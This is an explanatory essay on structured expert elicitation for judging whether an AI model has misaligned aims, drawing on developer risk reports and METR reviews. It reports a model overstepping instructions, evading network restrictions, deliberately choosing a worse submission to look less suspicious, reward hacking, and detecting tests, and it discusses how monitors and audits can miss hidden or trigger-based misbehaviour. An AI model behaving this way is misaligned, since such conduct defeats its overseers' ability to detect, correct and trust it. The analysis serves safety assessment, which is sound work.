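# Structured expert elicitation for judging whether an AI model has misaligned aims

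## What a panel would be asked, and what evidence it would see

Structured expert elicitation is a family of fixed, documented procedures for obtaining probabilities from several experts and combining them into one. Most of the methods come from nuclear safety, ecology and forecasting, where decisions often cannot wait for conclusive data. People might also use them to judge whether a particular AI model has misaligned aims, meaning goals that it pursues across situations and that its developer did not intend and would reject. Developers and outside bodies already study whether a model behaves, and is disposed to behave, as intended. These studies, called alignment assessments, produce transcripts, error rates, measurements of the model's inner workings and records of its training. No accepted formula turns that material into a probability that the model has misaligned aims, and asking a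 panel of experts is one way to estimate that probability.

### Misaligned aims

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of parameters until its outputs score well, rather than by writing goals into it, and what it learns to pursue can differ from what they intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this happens. Sometimes the score is a poor measure of the intended goal. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were correct, without making them correct more often. In other cases the model learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

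The coin agent navigated competently, but to the wrong place. An agent that set out for the coin and got lost would have had the right goal but too little ability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), a review of 19 studies, draws a related distinction between a system's capabilities (what it could do) and its propensities (what it tends to do with that ability).

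A single bad act is also weak evidence of a bad aim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Mythos Preview describes a researcher who asked an early version to end one evaluation job on a shared server. The model ended all similar jobs, for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful. After investigating this and comparable incidents, Anthropic was "fairly confident" that they were attempts to finish the user's task by unwanted means, not to pursue an unrelated hidden goal. The same tendency would point to an aim if it appeared in many situations, including those where carelessness or a misread instruction could not explain it.

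Misaligned aims can affect a model's behavior in few situations or many. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion document on the same model, distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which one broadly consistent misaligned agent is behind most of what the model does, from context-dependent misalignment, which only certain inputs trigger. As a rough measure of coherence, it proposes the fraction of all possible inputs that would trigger misaligned computation, as judged by someone with perfect insight into the model's internals. Nobody has such insight, so this fraction has not been measured.

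Some failures have no aim behind them. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), longer sequences of reasoning and action consistently made models' errors less coherent, and smarter models were not consistently more coherent. The paper concludes that advanced systems on complex tasks will probably fail in inconsistent ways, without pursuing any stable goal. Such failures can do a lot of harm, but they don't give a panel reason to answer yes when asked whether a model has misaligned aims.

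### Four kinds of evidence

Behaviour is the most plentiful kind of evidence. Anthropic collects it from staged scenarios and from logs of its staff's work with the model. Mythos Preview occasionally overrode instructions and common sense to get past a technical obstacle. Anthropic also saw the model being dishonest about such actions, or trying to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions, as counted by an automated monitor.

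Behavioural evidence is incomplete because an audit can miss things a model does rarely or only after a specific trigger. If a model does something once in 100,000 conversations, an audit of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it. Anthropic tested its auditors on a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw. This one slipped bugs into code, but only after several sessions that shared the same memory file. The audit missed the flaw, though the company's monitoring of deployed models caught it. Auditors had succeeded in earlier exercises of this kind, but only one of those involved a serious effort by the company to make the flaw difficult to find.

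One question is whether a model could deliberately misbehave rarely enough to avoid detection. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to take a harmless action 1% of the time, over 4,000 attempts in each of several settings. The model never took the action unless the prompt contained a random string or a recipe for generating randomness, and even then it acted at less than half the requested rate. This is mildly reassuring about misbehavior that occurs at random, but it has no bearing on whether a model could misbehave only when it sees a particular trigger.

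A model's own statements include its answers to questions and its reasoning text, the working it writes out before it answers. In one test of AI research skills, Mythos Preview had found an unfair route to near-perfect scores. Its reasoning text shows it comparing several submissions and picking a worse-scoring one to look less suspicious. Anthropic reports this as the exception in an otherwise reassuring check for deliberate underperformance. Candid passages like this are valuable evidence, but their absence proves much less. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete picture of its reasoning. In about 8% of the episodes of reinforcement learning (training by reward), a technical error also exposed the reasoning text to the code that computes rewards, so training may have favoured text that looks good. Anthropic does not know how much this mattered, and relies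 on the narrower claim that the model would find it hard to do long step-by-step planning without leaving traces in the text.

Researchers can examine a model's internals instead of relying on what it writes. They look for patterns of numerical activity that go with a concept, then measure or suppress them. Anthropic suppressed the patterns associated with being tested and reran its behavioural audits. Cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions rose modestly, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The company concedes that it has no direct evidence that this technique would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real. Reading the patterns is also uncertain. Anthropic found that one of its two methods for detecting unspoken suspicion of a test was noisy and only weakly correlated with the other.

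The fourth kind of evidence is knowledge of training. Anthropic had each of its reinforcement-learning environments scored out of 100 for whether it might reward broad ambitions or the pursuit of power, and none scored above 18. However, the scorer was an early version of Mythos Preview itself. Staff reviewed by hand every environment that scored above 5 and found nothing of concern. This helps, but the check was not independent, because the model's scores determined which environments they reviewed. Some sources of misalignment would also not show up in these records, such as habits a model carries over from its earliest training on general text, or bad lessons it learns from examples that look harmless individually.

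### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, matters most for behavioural evidence. It can bias results in either direction, since a model may behave well because someone is watching or badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest. Counting how often a model says it suspects a test gives only a lower bound on its awareness, since it can recognise a test without mentioning it.

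Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos Preview considered that it might be being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural suite. Spoken or unspoken awareness of being tested appeared in 7.6% of the model's turns in tests, compared with roughly 0.3% in a sample of real coding sessions. But the coding sessions were also tamer than the tests, and Anthropic acknowledges that real high-stakes work might arouse more suspicion. More realistic tests may not remove the problem. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the risks worth testing arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect that any such scenario is a test.

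According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator refused to deliver an alignment assessment because the model voiced awareness of testing so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Whether that was too cautious is debatable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites both the refusal and a finding by Knecht and colleagues that voicing awareness of a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. Anthropic's suppression experiment suggests some effect, concentrated in misuse. A panellist would have to judge how far either result applies to the behaviour in question. Logs of real use avoid this problem, but they contain fewer of the extreme situations that auditors construct.

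### Credence and calibration

A credence is a degree of belief stated as a probability. Stating one forces an assessor to commit on points that prose can leave vague, such as how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose that an assessor begins with a credence *p* that a model has misaligned aims, and that the audit would detect such aims with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the credence should become

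*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose two assessors both start with a 5% probability that the model has misaligned aims, then read the same report of an audit that found none. The one who thinks the audit catches nine cases in ten should drop to about 0.5%, while the one who thinks it catches three in ten should drop only to about 3.6%, which is about seven times as high.

Anthropic found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and lists three possible explanations: the model has no unknown dangerous tendencies, it has some and hid them, or it has some that the assessment didn't bring out. The company has "moderate confidence" that the first is significantly more likely. A panel would assign a probability to each explanation instead of describing its confidence in words.

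Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain on about three in ten of those days. A single outcome can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, unless they said 0% or 100% and were wrong. Calibration also doesn't make a forecaster informative. One who gives the yearly average every day may be perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Most importantly, checking calibration requires questions whose answers become known. Uuk and colleagues found no gold-standard measure for the properties they reviewed and no independent standard for how plausible loss of control is. Their verdict of "weakly plausible" describes the strength and direction of the evidence, and they state that it is not a probability.

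### Three wordings of the target question

The target question is the one whose answer the organisers want but do not know. Whether anyone can later find out who was right depends on how it is worded.

People want to know whether "the model has coherent goals its developer would reject", but in practice nobody can score a panel's answers to that question. Investigators might one day prove the statement true if they caught a model working towards the same end in many settings and found matching evidence in its internals. They could never rule such goals out, because a clean record fits both a model without them and one that hides them well. The exception is a model organism, whose makers know which goals they gave it. The statement also needs a threshold, since coherence comes in degrees.

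"A named body will publish such a finding within twelve months" is easy to score because the organisers can wait a year and look. But the answer depends on the body's access, methods and willingness to publish as well as on the model. Consider an expert who puts the chance of misaligned aims at 10%, the chance of publication if they exist at 20%, and the chance of a mistaken finding if they do not at 1%. The expert should answer 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01, or about 3%. A colleague who puts the chance of misaligned aims at 3%, the chance that the body would find and publish them at 70%, and the chance of a mistaken finding at the same 1% should also answer about 3%. Their answers match even though they differ threefold on the chance of misaligned aims, which is what the panel is meant to judge. And if the evaluator declines to report, as one has done, the question is scored as a no even though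 a report might have made it a yes.

The third version, "the model will do X in at least Y% of cases", stays closer to the model. Anthropic already publishes figures of this form. During training, Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Scoring such a question requires an exact description of X, a fixed population of cases and an agreed way of counting. Even the choice of denominator can cause problems, since Anthropic reports rates of concealment and dishonesty variously per interaction, per completion and per transcript. This version also does not cover why the model acted. The rate alone would not have shown that, in every case Anthropic observed, the model used its illicit network access only to complete the assigned task. Worse, one would expect a low rate both from a well-behaved model and from one that misbehaves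 only in cases that are not counted.

### Disagreement about words

Two panellists can give different numbers while expecting the same things to happen, if they mean different things by "goal". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts about AI risks in general, included the risk of AI "pursuing its own goals" in conflict with human ones. One participant objected that the AI has no goals of its own and that the harm comes from human values imprinted into the model. Another was willing to call any harmful action that humans didn't intend "pursuing a goal", even if the goal arose differently from a person's. These remarks don't show that the two would predict different behaviour from any given model.

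The same confusion could arise with Mythos Preview. The model has a habit of pushing past obstacles in different situations, which its developer does not want. One expert might call this a misaligned aim, to finish the task whatever the rules, while another might call it an intended aim with too little respect for limits. They would be using different definitions of a misaligned aim, so averaging their credences would not give a meaningful result. The organisers can prevent this by writing down beforehand which cases count. That leaves factual disputes, such as whether the audit would have caught a well-hidden goal, on which the experts' judgments are worth collecting.

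There are four positions on whether and how to collect numerical estimates from the experts. Some assessors would instead publish a reasoned verdict in words, as developers now do, because they think a number would imply more precision than the evidence supports. Advocates of structured discussion would have experts estimate privately, compare their reasons and then revise. Those who favour weighting by tested accuracy would first ask the experts questions with checkable answers, known as seed questions, and give more weight to those who score well. Others would weight all experts equally because they doubt that such tests can reliably identify the better judges.

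## The case for reasoned verdicts without a number

AI developers who publish a judgement of a model's aims tend to write it as an argument that ends in a verbal grade. They divide the risk into claims, give the evidence for each and conclude that the risk is, say, "very low". Outside reviewers may then check whether the evidence supports that conclusion. Anthropic has worked this way since 2025 and has changed its main grade once.

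### From "very low" to "low"

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented the first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that might later arise under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing risks from its models. The report covers sabotage risk, the risk that a model takes misaligned actions on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. A model could have misaligned aims and still pose little sabotage risk if it were too weak, or too closely watched, to do much about them.

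In its full report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) called the risk of sabotage "very low, but not completely negligible". It based this judgment on the model's limited capabilities, its apparent lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and the company's monitoring and security. Anthropic warned that the risk might rise substantially if any one of these grounds became substantially weaker. It was "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals, which is the claim closest to the question a panel would be asked. It gave no probability of sabotage because it did not think it understood the routes to harm well enough for its staff to agree on a precise figure.

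The next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, came in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy page that it was getting harder to rule out that new models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than the company liked. It had therefore promised a sabotage report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 again found the risk very low but not negligible, but used a different argument. The new argument started with prior expectations about such a model, then drew on the alignment assessment, and ended with a claim that the model could not have undermined that assessment.

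Later that month Anthropic began to issue reports covering all its deployed models, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for February kept sabotage as its first threat. In April, Anthropic still graded the risk "very low" in its document on Claude Mythos Preview, although it judged the risk higher than for previous models, so the grade did not reflect the increase.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August renamed the threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and raised its grade from "very low" to "low". Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, quoted Anthropic as adding that its arguments "likely still support" the "very low" grade. The company raised the grade to allow for the chance that its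 argument was wrong, without identifying a failed step.

### How the August report models misalignment

The August report covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2. *Making Sense of the Misalignment Risk Model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the report's formula. The formula is for the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned computations in these models, after accounting for safeguards. Anthropic divides this total into harm from deliberately engineered misalignment, harm from naturally arising misalignment through eight listed pathways, and harm from naturally arising misalignment by any other route. The pathways include tampering with safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and a model copying itself to computers outside the company's control.

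The definition of misalignment quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers more than misaligned aims. A computation counts as misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave). One such computation is enough for misalignment, even if nobody can observe it and it doesn't come from a lasting goal.

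For the eight pathways, Anthropic separates misalignment it has reason to think exists ("known") from misalignment it does not know about. It then splits the unknown kind into pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment, which testing could miss. The risk from each is

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unprevented.

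Anthropic fills in these terms with words. Its verdicts come out roughly as follows.

| Kind of misalignment | Occurrence and harm | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It occurs, but expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Anthropic describes its Risk Reports on its policy page as documents that "quantify risk". The August report has the form of a calculation, but a reader cannot do the calculation because "somewhat low" and "very low" cannot be multiplied.

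Most of these verdicts depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is not part of the formula. Anthropic uses this term for the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate and restrain them. A clean record counts more in a model's favour when the model is less able to hide misbehaviour. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic accepts this dependence and says many of its other claims would fail if this one did. He also doubts that the company would notice trouble as reliably as it assumes. He points out that in one set of evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that Anthropic found out only through a large later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

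### What METR saw, and where it disagreed

The developer writes both the argument and the grade, so much depends on who checks them. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic used its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from its alignment assessments and the evidence behind an earlier ruling on Opus 4's capabilities. METR also sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for instance that nobody had trained the model directly to keep signs of scheming out of its reasoning text. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. By the time it wrote the review, it had interviewed one, whose account showed no substantial inconsistency with those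 answers.

These questions led to at least one correction. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning text. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR had to take other points on trust, including estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

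METR accepted the main conclusion and agreed that each of the nine pathways in the pilot contributed little expected catastrophic risk, but it questioned the strength of the reasoning. Anthropic had good evidence for its argument that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning the side task whenever it reasoned at length in text. METR replied that wanting something its developer would reject, or recognising a test, might not be a complex task. Training could have taught the model to do either without writing anything down. METR therefore thought Anthropic's conclusions about the model's propensities, and about how reliable its monitoring was, "may be overconfident".

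METR also thought that Anthropic had given too much weight to its exercises with model organisms. Auditors had found the planted flaw, but it was broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding it was little evidence that they could find rarer or subtler ones. METR was also concerned about reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by cheating at its task. Anthropic had penalised the cheating it caught, which might have taught the model to cheat where it would not be noticed. The company's main evidence against this was that cheating in the model's code and mentions of cheating in its reasoning text had declined at the same rate. METR did not think it was obvious what rates to expect from a model that was learning to hide its cheating.

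METR still agreed that the risk was low, mostly because Opus 4 was not very capable and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. Those reasons become weaker as models improve, so a verdict upheld because one model is weak gives little assurance about the aims of a stronger one.

METR's review of the August 2026 report was smaller. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked from the internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. They had started work before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future. In a section heading of a later post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*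 (2026), Mowshowitz sums up the outcome as METR questioning the method and affirming that the risk is low. In both reviews METR depended heavily on evidence that Anthropic had produced with its own tools, so METR's agreement is not a second, independent measurement.

### Why a developer might refuse to give a number

A number can suggest that someone has measured something. If Anthropic had written "0.4%" instead of "very low", readers would reasonably have asked why it was not 0.2% or 2%, and the company had no data to distinguish these. Any such figure would depend heavily on guesses about how well the tests work, as did the very different credences that the two assessors drew from the same clean audit.

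People can also repeat a number without the reasons behind it. A 1% risk could mean that a model probably has no bad aims, or that it may well have them but would fail to act on them. These cases call for different precautions, and the risk in the second rises as soon as the model becomes more capable. With a written argument, a critic can challenge a particular step and see which conclusions depend on it. METR did this when it questioned whether hiding a goal is a complex task and traced how that doubt affected the claims about monitoring.

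Written arguments also make it easier to find out later what went wrong. In August, Anthropic changed its February verdict on chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web reported. The February argument had left out the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, on which the company's biological-weapons filters had not been running for eleven months. Anyone comparing the two reports can see what the first one missed, but they could not have learned this from two percentages alone.

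A harder objection to answer is that small errors in the confidence assigned to each part of a long argument compound. *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (Barrett et al., 2025) considers how much confidence each part of an argument needs if the whole is to be believed. Being 95% confident in an argument with seven parts requires about 99.3% confidence in each, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. At 98% in each part, confidence in the whole falls to about 87%. Hardly anyone can tell whether they are 98% or 99.3% sure that a model lacks strong covert capabilities, but using the lower figure for each part raises the chance that the argument fails from about 5% to 13%.

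Barrett and co-authors, who also tried using a panel of language models to produce such estimates, add that the calculation assumes the parts are independent and must all hold. If the parts tend to be true or false together, 98% confidence in each could allow up to 98% confidence in the whole. An argument with back-ups can also hold when one part fails. For example, a company that is wrong about a model's aims may still be right that its monitors would catch the model acting on them.

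When safeguards back up an alignment assessment, multiplying probabilities can create the opposite problem and make the risk look far too small. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of hidden misaligned aims at 5%, the chance that a model with such aims attempts serious harm at 10%, and the chance that safeguards miss the attempt at 20%. The product is 0.1%. But if the assessment has missed the model's aims, the safeguards may miss the attempt for similar reasons. If the chance that they miss it is really 80%, the risk is 0.4%, four times as high. Mowshowitz objects on these grounds to Anthropic's claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to limit harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment exists, Anthropic has by definition failed to detect it, and he would not expect the company to have prevented the harm.

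These are good reasons to distrust a number obtained by multiplying guesses, but weaker reasons to prefer words, because a verbal argument has the same structure and anyone who draws a conclusion from it must still combine the parts somehow. Anthropic graded the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and Mowshowitz observes that the total therefore can't be lower than "low". Yet the company held that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The two statements may be compatible if the grades are loose enough, but with figures a reader could add up the parts and check.

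The other objections also apply more to a figure given without explanation than to the use of figures at all. An assessor can publish a range alongside the argument and say which assumption affects the answer most. METR asked for something like the latter when it complained that the pilot did not make clear which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently.

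### What the words leave open

People can agree on a verbal estimate while disagreeing about the odds. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the CIA's national intelligence estimates, gave the classic example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office had reported that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their answers ranged from 80 to 20 against an attack to 80 to 20 in favour.

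Publishing definitions of probability terms does not ensure that readers interpret them as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, assigns a probability range to each of its terms, so that "very unlikely" means less than 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked volunteers what probabilities they thought sentences from the reports conveyed. The answers were closer to 50% than the official ranges, even among readers who had the definitions in front of them. Printing the range next to the term in each sentence brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meaning. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, found much the same across 24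 countries.

None of these studies used AI risk reports, and specialists who read one another's work may understand "very low" more uniformly than the public does, but their own documents give some reason to doubt this. In the summary of the 2025 review, METR agreed that the catastrophic sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was "low", and in the conclusions it agreed that the risk from internal use of Opus 4 was "very low". In the system card for Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) at first described alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body, and corrected the summary on 25 June. Seven weeks later, the main finding Axios reported was a move between the same two grades. Risk grades are also harder to interpret than the IPCC's terms because they combine an outcome's likelihood and severity.

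A verbal grade such as "low" can't be scored for accuracy. If a developer gives each of 100 models a 1% chance of misaligned aims and ten turn out to have them, the developer's estimates were too low. If it had called each risk "low" instead, it could claim that it meant ten in a hundred. This advantage of numbers is limited, because investigators may never establish whether a given model has misaligned aims. Scoring is most useful for questions that do get answers, such as how often the next model will try to get around a network restriction. For other questions, readers can still learn from a number what the assessor believes, though nobody can check whether the belief was right.

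As for false precision, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether fine distinctions between probabilities carry any information. The researchers took more than 800,000 forecasts from a tournament on world politics and rounded them into a few broad categories, like those of verbal scales. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. But the tournament's questions resolved within months or so, and forecasters could learn from the results. People who judge a model's aims get almost no such feedback, so their finer distinctions could well be noise. That would justify using wide ranges and round numbers, which are still more informative than "low".

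Developers who give verdicts in words still collect expert opinion, often informally. In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate the work of its junior researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* report (2026), most of the relevant tests had become too easy to be informative, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. For the August misalignment grade, Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review the draft with access to internal messages. The Next Web quotes its finding that the decision to raise the grade was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The published verdict does not show how far apart they were, and it might have been "low" whether they were arguing over 1% and 2% or over 1% and 20%.

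## The case for structured discussion: Delphi and the IDEA protocol

Advocates of structured discussion would have asked Anthropic's senior staff to write down probabilities before and after they debated the August grade. Publishing both sets of numbers would show how far apart they started and whether anyone changed their estimate. Critics could still examine the written reasons, so this approach keeps much of what people value in a purely verbal verdict.

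Structured discussion has two main versions. In the Delphi method, experts never meet, and an organiser passes anonymous estimates and reasons between them over several rounds. In the IDEA protocol, each expert makes a private estimate, talks directly with the others, and then makes a second private estimate.

### How Delphi works

The Delphi method comes from RAND, a research institute that did much of its early work for the US Air Force. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) describe giving seven experts, four of them economists, a series of questionnaires and telling them between rounds what the others had answered. The experts had to estimate how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs a successful Soviet attack on the United States would take. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to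 360 bombs*, their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360, so the highest answer went from a hundred times the lowest to about twice the lowest. No such attack ever happened, so nobody could check whether the true number was in that final range.

RAND's researchers designed the Delphi procedure to avoid the faults of ordinary committees. Dalkey describes three in *The Delphi Method* (1969). The person who talks most has a large influence on the group's opinion, although how much someone talks has very little to do with their knowledge of the subject. Much of the conversation serves the interests of the members or the group instead of helping to solve the problem. And people shift their answers towards what everyone else seems to think.

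Anonymity is meant to counter dominant members and pressure to conform. A junior engineer can contradict a director, and the director can change their mind without losing face. Controlled feedback, in which the organiser passes on only estimates and reasons, is meant to cut out irrelevant talk. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which experts fill in four questionnaires, and those whose answers fall outside the middle half of the group are invited to defend or reconsider them.

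Committees also tend to negotiate a joint statement, which hides dissent. A Delphi organiser instead calculates the group's answer from the final estimates, usually as a median, so nobody has to agree to it. A committee may also sit until its most stubborn members get their way. Delphi addresses this with a stopping rule, under which the organiser either fixes the number of rounds in advance or stops once the answers barely change between rounds.

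A simple argument supports taking the median even without feedback. Wherever the truth lies, at least half of the experts are no closer to it than the median is. If the truth is above the median, for instance, everyone who answered below the median is further away. So for someone who can't tell which expert is best, the median will do at least as well as a randomly chosen expert at least half the time. Dalkey also warns that a group holds at least as much misinformation as any one of its members.

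To test whether feedback improves on this, RAND ran ten experiments in 1968 with 14 groups of university students, who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 general-knowledge questions. Anonymous feedback improved the group's estimates more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made them worse. But these were questions of the kind found in an almanac, so someone in the group may have half-remembered the right answer.

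### How IDEA works

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Its users accept the risks of conversation because they want experts to question each other's evidence, which is hard to do through questionnaires. Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues describe the steps in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability* as follows.

1. Investigate. A varied group of experts reads the questions, asks what they mean, looks at the evidence and gives private estimates. Five to nine people can be enough.
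2. Discuss. The experts see how their estimates compare with everyone else's. A facilitator helps them to find out where they have read a question differently, and to test each other's reasons.
3. Estimate. Each expert gives a second and final estimate in private.
4. Aggregate. The organisers combine the final estimates with a formula, usually giving each expert equal weight.

Unlike many Delphi studies, IDEA has only one round of discussion and one chance to revise, and nobody is asked to reach a consensus.

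When the question asks for a quantity, each expert gives four answers in order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. The bounds come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Letting experts choose their own confidence level also reduces overconfidence compared with asking everyone for a fixed interval, such as 90%.

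The organisers then stretch or shrink the intervals so that they all represent 90% confidence. Suppose an expert's best estimate for the number of incidents in a year is 10, and the expert is 60% confident that the number is between 6 and 18. Since 90 is one and a half times 60, the organisers multiply the distance from 10 to each bound by one and a half, which gives a range of 4 to 22. The expert needs to see the new range and be able to change it in the second round, because stretching can make a modest interval so wide that it is almost uninformative.

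The fourth part suits quantities that someone could later measure, such as the share of training episodes in which a model tries to get around a network restriction. It makes less sense for whether a model has misaligned aims, because the answer is yes or no and no measurement would show that the "true probability" was between 2% and 10%. For such questions the organisers can leave out the fourth part and read the range as a sign of how firmly the expert holds the best guess.

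### A test on aircraft losses

Hemming and colleagues tried IDEA with Australia's Department of Defence, which was considering an aircraft, given the pseudonym Skua, that its forces had never flown. Another country's air force had flown it, so the experts had to say how Australian losses would differ because of factors such as weather or inexperienced crews. The organisers also included questions to which they knew the answers, and 14 of these were usable for scoring. Twenty experts completed both rounds, but eleven had come across at least one of the answers in advance, some because they misread the instructions and followed links they were meant to avoid. The scores therefore come from only nine people.

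The nine experts were badly overconfident. A well-calibrated expert's 90% intervals should contain the truth on 12 or 13 of 14 questions, but the median expert's contained it on five, or 36%. Averaging the nine experts' distributions with equal weights raised coverage to 13 of 14, or 93%, before any discussion. The experts' narrow intervals often missed in different places. The averaged distribution's intervals were about twice as wide as a typical expert's and covered more of the values between them.

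After discussion, eight of the nine individuals were better calibrated, with intervals that typically contained two or three more of the correct answers, and seven gave more accurate best guesses. But six of the nine still failed the study's test of statistical accuracy. The average's intervals still contained 13 of the 14 answers, and its best guesses improved only slightly. Since its coverage could hardly improve, the study can't show how much discussion adds to averaging when the average is poor. The study also had no group that revised its answers without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions twice.

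The discussion also had benefits that the scores do not measure. The experts discovered that one question about the Skua had two reasonable readings, so the organisers split it in two. A second facilitator wrote down the arguments, which produced a list of more than 200 factors that might raise or lower losses. The organisers felt that people argued more seriously in a room than they had in remote exercises, but that strong personalities were harder to manage there, a problem Dalkey had also identified in face-to-face groups.

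### What has been tried on AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the largest of these exercises on AI, the survey of 272 experts who could not agree on whether an AI has goals. The survey was a Delphi study with three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people finished all three. It covered 24 kinds of risk, including AI systems acting against human goals or values. For each risk they claimed to know about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). After each round, they saw histograms of the group's answers and other people's anonymous reasons.

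On average, the experts gave misaligned AI about a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody took further precautions, and 9% if governments and companies made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risk. These averages hide a lot of disagreement. Experts' severity estimates differed most on the probability of catastrophe, and misalignment was among the risks with wider disagreement. The study attributes this to a lack of past cases for estimating a base rate, and concludes that its method exposed such disagreements but did not resolve them. The design may also have discouraged experts from revising their estimates. To save time, the organisers filled in each later questionnaire with the expert's earlier answers, so it was easiest to leave them unchanged.

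IDEA has also been tried on AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, used it to estimate how much language models help people carry out cyberattacks. They split an attack into stages and asked experts about each stage at around five levels of AI ability. A typical question gives the hardest coding task that an imagined model can reliably solve and asks how likely a criminal group using that model would be to develop a certain piece of malware. Experts answered in four parts, and people with strong forecasting records questioned their reasons during the discussion.

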